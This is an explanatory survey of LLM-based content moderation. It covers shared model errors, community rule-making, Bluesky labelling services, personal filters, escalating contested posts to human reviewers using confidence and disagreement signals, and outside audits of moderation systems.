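The broadest evidence of shared errors comes from outside moderation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. The errors of more accurate models were more alike, even when different companies had built the models.

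The researchers also simulated a job market in which each firm picked a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any of the 20 firms, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had chosen applicants independently. Some of them may have been poor candidates, since every firm was filling the same job.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline, models and questions the researcher chooses. For example, if one wrong option on a multiple-choice question is a popular misconception, two unrelated models could both choose it, and the 33% agreement expected by chance would be too low a baseline.

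Moderation systems disagree a good deal. Fasching and Lelkes found that average scores for hateful sentences about "woke people" ranged from 0.417 on OpenAI's endpoint to 0.943 on Mistral's. OpenAI's average was barely above its flagging threshold, so its endpoint probably let many of these sentences through. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) reports that toxicity models often disagreed even about texts on which all the human annotators agreed.

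Different moderation systems can still share a weakness. In Chance and Chang's test on reclaimed slurs, nearly every system matched people's labels for posts containing the n-word no better than random guessing would. These errors burden Black users most, although the systems may have made them on different posts.

The seven systems Fasching and Lelkes tested also seem to have learned roughly the same values about which groups deserve protection. Averaged across the systems, hateful sentences scored 0.82 when they targeted a sexual orientation and 0.79 when they targeted a race, but only 0.50 when they targeted an interest group such as animal rights activists.

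So current systems don't enforce one uniform standard, though platforms that all license the same model would be much more alike than the systems in these tests. Wisniak recommends that platforms use several models. Suppose two classifiers each wrongly flag 5% of permitted posts. Both would flag the same post in 0.25% of cases if their mistakes were independent, and in 5% if their mistakes were identical. Real pairs probably fall in between, so a second model would catch some of the first one's errors. But it can't help people who object to the rule itself, because they need someone other than the platform to set the standard.

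### Consulting members and letting them write the rules

The smallest step is to ask people what they think of the rules. *Bluesky Community Guidelines Input* (Keller, Husovec and Knodel, 2025), a response to Bluesky's 2025 review of its guidelines, discusses the independent moderators around the network instead of the guidelines themselves, and argues that the cost of some of their work was holding them back. A company can ignore such advice, and people with the time and expertise to write it are unlikely to be typical users.

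Members have more control where they write the rules themselves, as on Wikipedia and in many Reddit forums. *Challenges in Restructuring Community-based Moderation* (2024) notes that these members typically still have to follow the platform's rules, and that democratic governance can slow decisions and long-term planning. *PolicyCraft* (2024) proposes that members draft policies together by discussing specific cases.

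Rules that communities write for their own members can be hard for a model to apply. *Safeguarding Decentralized Social Media* (2024) had LLMs check posts against the rules of individual servers on Mastodon, a network of independently run communities. The models struggled when a server's only rule was something like "be good". One model applied the rule "Don't Be A Ballox" to a hateful post, but the post also broke that server's ban on hate speech, so the example doesn't show that the model understood the first rule. On Reddit, *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) found that models prompted with rules reached only moderate accuracy and had trouble with local rules that went beyond incivility and hate speech.

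Much of what a community wants isn't in its written rules. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise which comments a community values. The researchers took 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities and asked models to separate those in the top 5% by votes from those in the bottom 70%. The score below is the chance that a model ranks a valued comment above one of the others, so guessing gives 0.50.

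| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given only the comment | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o, also given the community's description and the comment being answered | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuned, with the same information | 0.71 |
| ModernBERT, trained on all 15 communities together | 0.73 |
| ModernBERT, trained separately for each community | 0.74 |

With basic prompts, the LLMs missed over 80% of the valued comments, including in-jokes, casual humour and personal experience. A small model trained on examples did much better. The last two rows differ only slightly, even though each separate model learned from 4,000 comments and the combined one from 60,000. One local example was apparently as useful as many examples from elsewhere.

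The test is about praise, so it doesn't measure how well the models would choose posts to remove. Votes also depend on luck and timing, which limits how well any model could do. The results do show that low toxicity doesn't reliably predict what a community likes, since ranking comments from least to most toxic scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, object more broadly to having models apply a community's rules. When volunteers apply a rule, they draw on their knowledge of the community, argue about unclear cases and revise the rule as norms change. If a model takes over, they lose practice at this and may start rewording rules to suit the model. The developer's instructions to the model also outrank the community's, so instructions the community doesn't control can override rules that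 seem firm.

Neumann and colleagues argue, without measurements, that LLMs should only assist or supplement human decisions. A community short of volunteers may not realistically be able to review everything by hand. It can limit what it loses by using an LLM if it publishes the exact prompt and its members keep deciding disputed cases.

### Mod-Guide and texts supplied by a community

A community can also supply explanations of what hurts its members and why. Das, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Mod-Guide*, tried this with two minorities in Bangladesh, Hindus and the Chakma, an Indigenous people. They were interested in insensitive speech, which disregards or belittles a group's beliefs without being openly hateful. Their system has three parts:

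1. **The corpus.** For a month in late 2024, 11 Hindu and 11 Chakma participants shared posts they found insensitive in private Facebook and WhatsApp groups. They explained each choice from scripture, documents on Indigenous rights or their own lives. This produced 53 examples about Hindus and 79 about the Chakma.
2. **Retrieval.** When someone submits a text, software searches the corpus for the two most similar passages and gives them to GPT-4 along with the text. This is called retrieval-augmented generation.
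3. **The role.** The prompt tells GPT-4 to respond as a teacher, mediator, judge, representative or protector. The teacher suggests kinder wording, for example, while the judge rules on whether to keep the text.

In one example, a post told people who wanted the army out of the Chittagong hills, where many Chakma live, that "[you] don't even know that you don't know much". GPT-4 without retrieval found nothing insensitive in the post. With retrieval, it called the post dismissive and suggested inviting discussion. An expert from the Indigenous community thought the second answer was more accurate.

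Two experts, one for each community, compared GPT-4's answers with and without retrieval on ten randomly chosen posts. The Hindu expert found the answers without retrieval mostly correct but shallow, and those with retrieval more nuanced. Neither version flagged a vulgar insult to Indigenous women in one post, although both flagged another word in it. Retrieval also changed the wording of the answers much more than chance would explain, but that doesn't show the answers were better.

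Finally, 15 people from majority and minority groups chose the most useful of the five roles for a sample of texts. Their preferences differed by ethnicity (p = 0.010) but not detectably by religion (p = 0.596). The group was so small that a larger study could easily change either result. Participants compared the roles only with each other, so the study doesn't show whether users prefer answers with retrieval.

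Das and colleagues did not measure an error rate, and their test could not have provided a fair one. They took the test posts from the same corpus that the software searched, so it could retrieve the participants' explanation of the post it was evaluating. All 132 were also posts that someone had found insensitive, so a system that flagged every mention of Hinduism would have done well. An operator would need to test the software on new posts, including harmless ones about the same subjects.

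The approach still has practical advantages. Members can add or withdraw an explanation without retraining the model, and a reviewer can see which passage the software retrieved. Because the corpus is small, a community could read all of it and debate what belongs in it.

### What Modular Pluralism would need

Modular Pluralism goes further than supplying texts by merging answers from separate community models into one chatbot reply. But an operator can't merge opposite verdicts on a post in the same way.

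To adapt the method, an operator would first need each community model to return a verdict or a score, and would then need a rule for resolving conflicts between them. One option is to let the forum where a post appears decide, which works until someone shares the post elsewhere. Another is to average the scores, but then large or numerous communities could outvote the one the post is about.

Each model would also need its own labelled examples and audit. Goyal and colleagues used 4,000 training comments per community, more than a small group could easily label by hand. Checking every post with several models would multiply the computation needed, so the operator might run them only when a general classifier was uncertain. We can't tell from results on the quality of chatbot answers whether any of this would work.

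### Subscribing to independent labelling services

Bluesky, which had 41.4 million users at the end of 2025 according to its transparency report for that year, lets people outside the company moderate too. Anyone can run a labelling service, which reads the public stream of posts and attaches labels such as "rude" or "satire", according to Bluesky's account of its moderation architecture. A service may use volunteers, votes or AI models. Users choose which services to subscribe to and whether to hide posts with a given label, see a warning first or ignore the label. They can also send reports to any service they subscribe to.

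Bluesky's app always applies the company's own moderation service as a baseline. Users can adjust how the app treats many of the labels, and those who reject the service can switch to another app on the same network without losing their contacts.

In *Open or Blocked Skies*, Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues (2026) collected data on 34 million accounts in April 2025 and found 307 active labelling services. Community services had issued 34.5 million labels, nearly three times as many as Bluesky's official services, though these counts don't measure how many people used the labels or how accurate they were.

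Uptake is better documented for blocklists, a simpler tool that hides every post by the accounts on a list. Only 2.5% of users subscribed to one. Just 0.043% of users had created the lists in use, and 79 of them ran the 100 most popular lists, which had two-thirds of all subscriptions. These 79 people, whom nobody elected, therefore did much of the community's moderation, and their mistakes could affect many users. Nearly a third of the accounts on blocklists had never posted anything, and some of those were on lists meant to stop spam.

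The lists enforce different standards. Some target political groups, while others target spam, pornography or AI-generated art. Sokoto and colleagues trained one model to predict whether anyone would block a given user, and it reached an F1 of 0.72. Models trained to predict who was on a particular list did much better.

### Training or prompting a personal filter

A personal filter gives the user the most control. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, 37 people who could not program marked which of 100 YouTube comments on political topics they would want removed, choosing 35 on average. For half of the comments, at least a quarter of participants disagreed with the majority, so a shared filter would have disappointed many of them. Participants then had 15 minutes to build a filter with each of three methods: labelling comments, writing keyword rules and writing prompts.

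| | Prompts compared with labels | Prompts compared with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | +20.5 points | +23.2 points |
| Precision | +7.4 points (could be chance) | −2.3 points (could be chance) |
| F1 | +0.141 | +0.105 |
| Accuracy | −0.3 points (could be chance) | +0.1 points (could be chance) |

Prompting caught about seven or eight more of the 35 unwanted comments. Overall accuracy barely changed, so prompting must also have hidden about as many extra comments that the participant wanted to keep. That is a good trade for someone who finds abuse distressing, but not for someone who mainly fears missing part of a discussion.

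Participants who wrote prompts reached 95% of their best F1 within five minutes on average, then made little progress. They tended to add new kinds of unwanted comment instead of refining their existing instructions, which many found harder. People rated labelling less demanding and less frustrating than the other methods, and it suited those who knew what they disliked but couldn't define it. Rules worked best for a specific topic, such as a bombing that someone didn't want to read about.

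The filters classified comments without access to the video, so they couldn't identify the ones that were irrelevant to it. The experiment also lasted only one session, and people's preferences change. A filter for everyday use would need to let people correct it while they scroll.

### Objections to local control

A community that writes its own rules can use them against its own minorities. Most of the Hindu participants in Das and colleagues' study came from underprivileged castes, which kept the corpus from reflecting only the views of dominant castes. Das and colleagues still warn that community-informed moderation may reproduce inequalities of power. An outvoted group can start its own forum, but it would lose its audience. A right of appeal to someone outside the community and a few platform-wide rules that no vote can override would protect members better.

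Personal filters are limited in a different way, because they change only what their owners see. Someone whose address appears in a threatening post can hide the post, but everyone else can still read the address. Sokoto and colleagues estimate that being added to a blocklist did not make users less active or less popular, and could even have the opposite effect. They see this as an advantage, since people can choose what they see without silencing others. That is a fair defence when a post is merely annoying, but a person who is threatened needs the post taken down.

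Judging by the 2.5% figure, few people change their settings, so the default remains the standard for almost everyone. Still, 2.5% of Bluesky's users was more than 850,000 people, and those who attract the most abuse have the most reason to change their settings. Community rules avoid the problem because they apply to every member by default.

The law also limits how much control a platform can give communities and users. Bluesky removes material that is illegal to host, such as child abuse images, before labels are applied. It also runs separate labelling services for Germany, India, Turkey, Russia and Brazil to meet government demands, and users connecting from those countries can't switch them off. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) found that these services issued 115 labels in total in 2025, while the default service issued more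 than 18 million. On that evidence, legal demands left nearly all decisions open. But the country services don't publish which labels they apply, so users can't check in advance what a government has asked Bluesky to hide.

### One post under three standards

Suppose a wheelchair user writes in an online forum, "We cripples should park our chairs across the town hall door until the council builds a ramp." The platform forbids threats and attacks on disabled people.

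| Standard | Question it can settle | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Platform-wide rule | May the post appear anywhere on the service? | Yes, because it threatens nobody and the writer uses the slur about a group they belong to |
| Community rule | Does it belong in this forum? | A forum for disability campaigners keeps it, while a support group for newly injured people has voted to ban the word and removes it |
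| Personal filter | Does this reader want to see it? | A campaigner who hates the word hides the post, and everyone else in the forum still sees it |

The two forums can reach opposite decisions without either being wrong. The campaigner who dislikes the word doesn't have to persuade the others to stop using it.

If the writer adds a councillor's home address and suggests that everyone "make her regret it tonight", only the platform-wide rule can protect her. She may not belong to the forum or even use the service, so she may have no vote on the forum's rules, and a filter of her own wouldn't stop others from reading her address.

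How the original post should be judged also depends on whether the writer means "we cripples" as a description of themselves or as mockery, a question of fact that none of the three standards can settle. If the platform, the forum and the campaigner's filter all use the same model, and it treats "cripples" as abuse wherever it appears, the platform will remove the post before the forum's rule or anyone's filter can apply.

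## Sending contested cases to human reviewers

A platform can limit a classifier's mistakes by having people check some of its verdicts. If it can review only one post in twenty, it has to pick the posts where a human decision will help most. Platforms usually escalate the posts on which the classifier is least confident. Low confidence is a fairly good sign that the classifier is wrong, but often a poor sign that people disagree about the post.

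### Model error and human disagreement

In *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), OLMo-2-7B failed to flag the sentence "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools". The sentence contains no slur, but it plainly calls for excluding a group. The model made an error on a clear case, and a better model would get it right.

Some cases would remain contested even with a better model. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) discuss a post claiming that "these people" have "completely lost touch with reality" and are destroying what "we built". Human ratings of the post varied widely, with a disagreement score of 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. One reader may see an attack on a group, while another sees an ordinary political complaint. Missing context may add to the disagreement, since the post doesn't identify "these people".

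A classifier can also be confident about a post that divides people. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) gives the example of the comment "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain". The classifier gave it a 96% probability of being toxic, but only 59% of human raters called it toxic. An operator who escalates only low-confidence verdicts would not send this comment to a reviewer.

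Carelessness explains some disagreement between annotators, but probably not most of it. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts on the border between hateful and merely offensive, for which annotators had also marked the words behind their decision. In 73.1% of the pairs who chose different labels, the marked words overlapped substantially, so both people had noticed much the same thing but disagreed about whether it was hateful.

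A well-calibrated classifier can still be highly confident about a contested case. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text that 60% of people label one way and 40% the other. A model that predicts the majority label with 100% confidence has no calibration error, because the majority label counts as correct, but its confidence doesn't reflect the 40% who disagreed.

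### Signals for choosing posts

| Signal | How the operator gets it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a number along with its verdict | The numbers are coarse and often too high |
| Token probability | Read the probability the model gave to "unsafe" and to "safe" | Some commercial services hide it |
| Disagreement among models or prompts | Run the post several times and compare the verdicts | It multiplies the cost, and the runs may share a blind spot |
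| Trained disagreement predictor | Train a model on posts that several people labelled | It needs many labels for each post |
| Conformal prediction | Convert the classifier's probabilities into a set of possible verdicts | It inherits the faults of those probabilities |

An operator might use conformal prediction to produce a set of verdicts that, at least 90% of the time, contains the label people would choose.

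1. The operator sets aside labelled posts that the classifier did not train on, here 99 of them. These form the calibration set.
2. Each post gets a non-conformity score, which measures how badly the classifier did on it. A simple version is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the label people chose. If people permitted a post and the classifier gave "permitted" 30%, the score is 0.70.
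3. The operator sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as the cut-off. In general, the position is 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, where n is the number of posts. Suppose the 90th score is 0.62.
4. For a new post, the operator works out the score that each possible label would have, and keeps every label that scores 0.62 or less.

| | Score for "breaks the rules" | Score for "permitted" | Verdict set |
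|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier gives 95% to "breaks the rules" | 0.05 | 0.95 | Breaks the rules |
| Classifier gives 55% to "breaks the rules" | 0.45 | 0.55 | Both labels |

The software acts on the first post and sends the second to a reviewer.

The 90% guarantee holds only while new posts resemble the calibration set. It is also an overall rate, so results for one group of users can be much worse.

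With only two labels, this procedure amounts to escalating every post with a probability between 38% and 62%. It gives the operator a principled way to choose that band but doesn't change which posts look most uncertain. The comment about the functioning brain, at 96%, would still get a single verdict.

Lai and colleagues used non-conformity scores to compare four small models with individual annotators, without building verdict sets. They counted "ghost predictions", which are ratings that a model chose but no annotator did. The models' uncertainty generally rose as annotators disagreed more. But the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were more confident in their ghost predictions than those with 1 or 1.5 billion. The larger models usually made fewer of these errors, but sending only low-confidence cases to human reviewers would be less likely to catch them.

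### How well confidence finds mistakes

Hu tested six general LLMs and four guard models on about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, from seven public safety datasets. The table shows results for the general models. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence, read from its token probabilities, and how often it was right. The last two columns show what happens if people review the half of the items the model is least confident about.

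| Model | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Calibration error | Wrong on all items | Wrong on the unreviewed half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 0.126 | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 0.168 | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 0.195 | 20.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 0.197 | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 0.127 | 32.2% | 24.7% |
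| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 0.368 | 46.4% | 33.2% |

OLMo has almost the lowest calibration error, but it misses more than half of the harmful items. Even if people reviewed half of its verdicts, about a quarter of the rest would be wrong, and few platforms could review half of their posts. If an operator reviewed the fifth of Gemma's verdicts with the lowest confidence, about 36% of those would be wrong, roughly twice the share in a random sample.

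All six models were overconfident. Hu corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw score $z$ by a number $T$ chosen on labelled examples:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/T}}$$

For Gemma, the best temperature $T$ was about 6.2, which turns a probability of 99% into 68%. Temperature scaling cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. This helps an operator who escalates every post below a fixed confidence, but it doesn't change how posts rank by confidence, so an operator with room for 500 reviews would send the same 500 posts with or without it.

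Stated confidence was better calibrated than token probability for all six models, but token probability was better at ranking posts by how likely the model was to be wrong. A model that is right 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence, for example, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone choose which of two posts to send to a reviewer.

The four guard models wrongly flagged 4% to 19% of harmless items, compared with an average of 33% for the general models. But Llama Guard 3 missed 35% of harmful items, and ShieldGemma missed 50%, partly because its policy covers only four kinds of harm. These results suggest that a model can wrongly flag few harmless items and still miss many harmful ones. They are weaker evidence of how current models perform, because the general models in this test are small and mostly old, and ordinary traffic contains far less harmful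 content than the test set.

Combining signals can considerably improve the choice of posts to send to reviewers. Bachar, Levi and colleagues, most of whom work for the moderation company Zefr, trained a simple statistical model to estimate whether an LLM's verdict was right (*LLM Performance Predictors*, 2026). The model used token probabilities, stated confidence and two extra answers the LLM could give: that the evidence was insufficient, or that the policy's definition didn't settle the case. A reviewer can look for missing evidence, but a gap in the definition should go to whoever writes the rules.

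On OpenAI's 2022 moderation set, this model escalated 148 of GPT-4o mini's verdicts, compared with 331 for the best signal based on token probabilities alone. Based on the published scores, about 71% of the 148 were mistakes, compared with about 35% of the 331, so reviewers would spend much less time checking correct verdicts. The gains were smaller on a set of videos in 12 languages, and some models showed none.

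The paper overestimates the money saved by human review. It puts the cost at $38 with review and $127 without, but its formula subtracts the cost of each caught mistake from a total that already excludes it. Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at 0.64 times the cost of a mistake. At that rate, 148 reviews and the roughly 45 remaining mistakes cost as much as 140 mistakes. Without review there would have been 150 mistakes, so review saves about 7%.

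### How well the signals find disagreement

Yadav tested a cheap, unnamed commercial classifier on 142,658 public comments, each labeled with the share of raters who called it toxic. The aim was to find the contested comments, defined as the quarter on which raters were most divided. Yadav measured this with AUROC, the chance that a signal ranks a random contested comment above a random uncontested one, so guessing scores 0.5.

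The classifier's uncertainty scored 0.457 at identifying contested comments, so sending its least confident verdicts to human reviewers would find slightly fewer contested comments than picking at random. On a smaller set of 435 comments, the score was 0.562. Together, these results suggest that the classifier's confidence is nearly useless for this purpose here, rather than consistently worse than chance.

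Having the classifier also answer six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was an insult, a threat or an attack on someone's identity, took little extra effort and worked much better. Its average uncertainty over those six answers scored 0.750. But three other questions, on sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted a person, together scored only 0.52. The original six also scored only 0.52 on a second dataset, which covered hate speech rather than toxicity. An operator would have to find questions that match what its own users disagree about.

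The ranking reversed when Yadav measured penalties instead of disagreement. The penalty was 5 for leaving up a toxic comment, 1 for removing a harmless one, and 0.5 for a review. Escalating by confidence now did best, and using the six questions did hardly better than chance.

These penalties explain much of the result. If half the raters call a comment toxic, removing it has an expected penalty of 0.5, the same as sending it to review, so review has no advantage. If one rater in six calls it toxic, removing it and leaving it up both have an expected penalty of 0.83, and review reduces that by 0.33. Reviewers are therefore most useful on comments that most people find harmless. The classifier was so overconfident that when it gave a comment a 50% chance of being toxic, only about 24% of raters called it toxic, which happened to be close to one in six.

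The result also depends on treating a miss as five times as bad as a wrongful removal. When a miss counted as only twice as bad, the six questions did better. Choosing an escalation signal therefore involves judging how much wrongful removals matter relative to misses.

Wawer and Chudziak measured disagreement among prompts. They ran GPT-5.4 Nano on 1,000 hate speech items with five prompts, which stressed harm, context, community norms, free expression and the law. They compared the five verdicts and measured how similar the stated reasons were. The table gives the number of items in each group and the average human disagreement about them.

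| | At least four verdicts agree | Verdicts split three to two |
|---|---|---|
| Similar reasons | 41 items, 0.59 | 127 items, 0.81 |
| Different reasons | 197 items, 0.34 | 635 items, 0.73 |

People disagreed most where the prompts produced similar reasons but opposite verdicts. Using all four groups to find the quarter of items people disagreed on most gave an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for the split in verdicts alone, 0.64 for repeated answers to one prompt and 0.61 for stated confidence. A classifier trained on 200 human-labelled items scored 0.73, so the method's main advantage is that it needs few labels.

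The prompts' verdicts split on 762 of the 1,000 items, far too many for most review teams. Wawer and Chudziak suggest automating the decision when the prompts agree on both the verdict and the reasons. Their results don't support this well, because people disagreed more about those items than about items where the prompts reached the same verdict for different reasons, although 41 items is a small sample.

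Different prompts can also lead to different decisions for reasons unrelated to the post. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the errors in four of 12 tests changed from mostly over-flagging to mostly missing harm, or the reverse.

### Models trained on checkable answers

Many recent models learned to reason through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. Ni and colleagues tested whether this training makes models worse at predicting how people will disagree. They compared DeepSeek's R1 models with conventional models built on the same base models, from 8 to 671 billion parameters.

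On texts that strongly divided annotators, the R1 models did better in 9 of 50 matched comparisons. On random samples the results were mixed. The effect was also small for hate speech. Without examples in the prompt, the R1 models misjudged the share of annotators by 22 percentage points on average on the divisive posts, compared with 21 points for the conventional models when told to reason first and 23 when not.

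A newer model was also poor at finding contested comments. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, tested GPT-5.6 Terra on Arabic YouTube comments that three native speakers of each dialect had labelled for sexism. Its AUROC on this task was between 0.54 and 0.62, mostly no better than a simple program that counts words. GPT-5.6 Terra and two smaller fine-tuned models misclassified 30–45% of contested comments, compared with 9–23% of unanimous ones.

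This study can't show whether reinforcement learning is the cause, because it has no matched model trained without it. Three annotators also give a noisy measure of disagreement. If 20% of people would call a comment sexist, three annotators will still agree about it 52% of the time, so even a perfect predictor would score well below 1.

Training a model to match the split among annotators may help it find contested posts. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-3 8B this way in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*. On offensive posts, the correlation between its probabilities and the human split rose from 0.58 to 0.75, compared with 0.61 for reinforcement learning that rewarded only the majority label. These correlations overstate how well the model finds contested posts, because they partly reflect correct judgments of clear ones.

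An operator with several labels per post can also train a small model to predict disagreement directly. On a random sample of hate speech posts, the best small model in Ni and colleagues' tests predicted disagreement with a correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.46 for the best prompted LLM. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) also found a moderate correlation, but its models often underestimated disagreement on items that drew opposing views, the ones an operator would most want to escalate.

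### A budget of 500 reviews

Suppose 10,000 posts arrive, 1,000 of them are contested, and reviewers have time for 500. The operator can rank posts by the classifier's uncertainty or by its uncertainty on the six narrower questions. The calculation assumes that Yadav's AUROCs hold for these posts. It also assumes that each signal's scores follow a bell curve for contested posts and another, equally wide, for the rest. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is then

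$$d = \sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.750 gives a distance of 0.95. To leave 500 posts above it, the cut-off must be 1.82 standard deviations above the average for uncontested posts. About 19% of contested posts and 3.4% of the others score higher than that.

| Ranking | Contested posts among the 500 | Contested posts nobody reviews |
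|---|---|---|
| Classifier's uncertainty (0.457) | 37 | 963 |
| Random order (0.5) | 50 | 950 |
| Six narrower questions (0.750) | 192 | 808 |

Selecting posts with the six questions finds five times as many contested posts as selecting them by the classifier's uncertainty. If the questions worked only as well as they did on the second dataset, they would find about 57. Even at the higher rate, the classifier decides four out of five contested posts without human review. An operator who cares about both serious errors and contested posts could divide the 500 review places between two rankings, one for each.

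### What review cannot fix

Reviewers' values differ too, so the decision on a contested post can depend on who reviews it. If 40% of reviewers would remove a post, two reviewers chosen at random will disagree about it 48% of the time. A majority vote among three reviewers would remove it 35% of the time, so the result would still depend on who was picked. When the same dispute recurs, the operator should settle it in the written rule or leave it to the communities concerned, and then treat similar posts alike.

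Lai and colleagues suggest sending uncertain posts to the reviewers whose judgements the model is least likely to reproduce. In most of their comparisons, the models' judgements were least like those of young men from sub-Saharan Africa. The figures barely changed between models. Lai and colleagues attribute this to shared training data, but the study's method could also have produced it. An operator should confirm the mismatch on its own posts before assigning reviewers this way.

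Review also takes time, so the platform must decide whether to leave a post up or hide it in the meantime. The better default depends on the rule the post may have broken. A threat left up can do harm before a reviewer reads it, while a news report hidden for three days has lost most of its audience.

Staffing cuts quickly lengthen the delay. Suppose a team that receives and reviews 500 escalated posts a day loses half its members, as Meta employees say some teams there have, but still receives as many posts. After 30 days, 7,500 posts are waiting, and a new one will wait 30 days for review. If the software closes old cases by applying the classifier's decision, the company can still report that it escalates contested posts, even though many of them never reach a reviewer.

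### Signs that escalation is failing

| Measurement | Warning sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting times, and the share of cases closed unread | Either keeps rising | Too few reviewers, or too many escalations |
| Mistakes in a random sample of posts that the classifier decided alone | Almost as common as in the review queue | The signal doesn't find the classifier's errors |
| How often two reviewers agree when they judge separately | As often on escalated posts as on random ones | The signal doesn't find contested posts |
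| Share of verdicts that reviewers reverse | Close to zero | The signal picks easy posts, or reviewers approve verdicts without much thought |
| Share of newly labelled posts whose label is in the verdict set | Below the 90% target | Posts have changed since calibration |

To find out why reviewers seldom reverse the classifier's verdicts, the operator can hide the verdicts from some of them. If those reviewers disagree with the classifier much more often, the others have been deferring to it.

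The random sample matters most because reviewers can't find mistakes in cases that never reach their queue. As in an audit, the operator needs a large enough sample for each language and each group at risk.

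## Letting outsiders inspect the system

An operator can estimate how often its classifier makes mistakes by checking a sample of its decisions, but users, researchers and regulators have to trust that estimate. They need five things to check it themselves.

| What an outsider needs | What stays hidden without it |
|---|---|
| The rules, in the wording the classifier receives | Whether a disputed removal was a mistake or followed the rule |
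| The model, or a way to send it test posts | Whether the verdict changes when only the group or dialect changes |
| The training and test data | Why a gap exists, and whether the test posts resembled real ones |
| Error rates by group and language on real posts | Faults that affect too few users to move the average |
| Records of decisions and appeals | Whether reviewers correct mistakes, and which system made them |

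Outsiders can show that a classifier is biased without seeing its training data, but they may not be able to tell why. For example, researchers have shown that Perspective API over-flags African American English. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) explains that Jigsaw, which made the tool, never documented who labelled the data or how. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the bias came from the annotators, their instructions or the texts they saw, so they can't say what to fix.

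### Three systems compared

The table compares gpt-oss-safeguard, whose weights anyone can download, with OpenAI's Moderation endpoint, which outsiders can only query, and Facebook's internal system.

| | gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI's Moderation endpoint | Facebook's internal system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Each operator writes its own and may keep them private | A fixed list of 13 categories | Public standards, but not the instructions given to the models |
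| Model | Anyone can run it and keep a copy | Anyone with an account can query it, but OpenAI can change it | No public access |
| Training data | Unpublished | Mostly unpublished | Unpublished |
| Error rates by group and language | Outsiders can measure them and repeat the test on the same model | Outsiders can measure them only for the current model | Meta reports them for EU languages but not for groups |
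| Decisions and appeals | Held by each operator | Held by each developer | Totals, plus a public database without the posts |

Open weights allow the most thorough audit of a model, but to audit a forum that uses the model, an outsider also needs the forum's prompt and threshold. Hartmann and colleagues warn that operators track changes to prompts no more carefully than companies tracked changes to models. Developers reach OpenAI's endpoint through a name that always points to the latest model, so if an audit repeated six months later gives a different result, the auditor may not know whether OpenAI replaced the model.

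Outsiders studying Facebook's moderation depend on what the company publishes. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes limits on how fast accounts can post, software that matches copies of known violations, and AI that can judge new material. Facebook removed 23.8 million ordinary posts and other items in the EU in the first half of 2025, 81% of them automatically. Without spam, the automated share was 66%. It was 49% for hateful conduct and 11% for violence and incitement. These figures combine matching with AI, so outsiders can't tell from them how many removals a classifier decided, let alone how many an LLM did.

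### User-led audits with IndieLabel

Experts test only for the faults they think of. Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022), in *End-User Audits*, built IndieLabel so that people without technical training could look for others. It works in four steps, which Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes:

1. The user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The selection covers the whole range, with extra comments near the threshold.
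2. In about 30 seconds, the tool trains a model to predict how the user would rate thousands of other comments. Like jury learning, it draws on other annotators' ratings, in this case from Perspective's training data.
3. The user picks a topic, such as a set of related insults, and sees where Perspective's scores differ from the predicted ratings.
4. The user reads the comments in question, selects examples and writes a report for the developer.

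An audit of several topics takes about half an hour. The 17 people who tried it found problems that experts had already reported and some that had received less attention, including veiled hate that Perspective missed and reclaimed slurs that it flagged. They disagreed about a slur for people with intellectual disabilities. Some objected only when a comment used it as an insult, while others wanted the word removed altogether.

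Seventeen people can show that a fault exists, but not how common it is. The tool also compares Perspective with predictions of the user's views, which are based on 20 ratings and may be wrong. Users who read the comments can notice when the tool wrongly predicts that Perspective flags too much, but they have no reason to check when it wrongly predicts that they agree with Perspective. The method requires individual annotators' ratings, which a company may not release. Even a sound report may change nothing, since outsiders must rely on public pressure if the developer ignores them.

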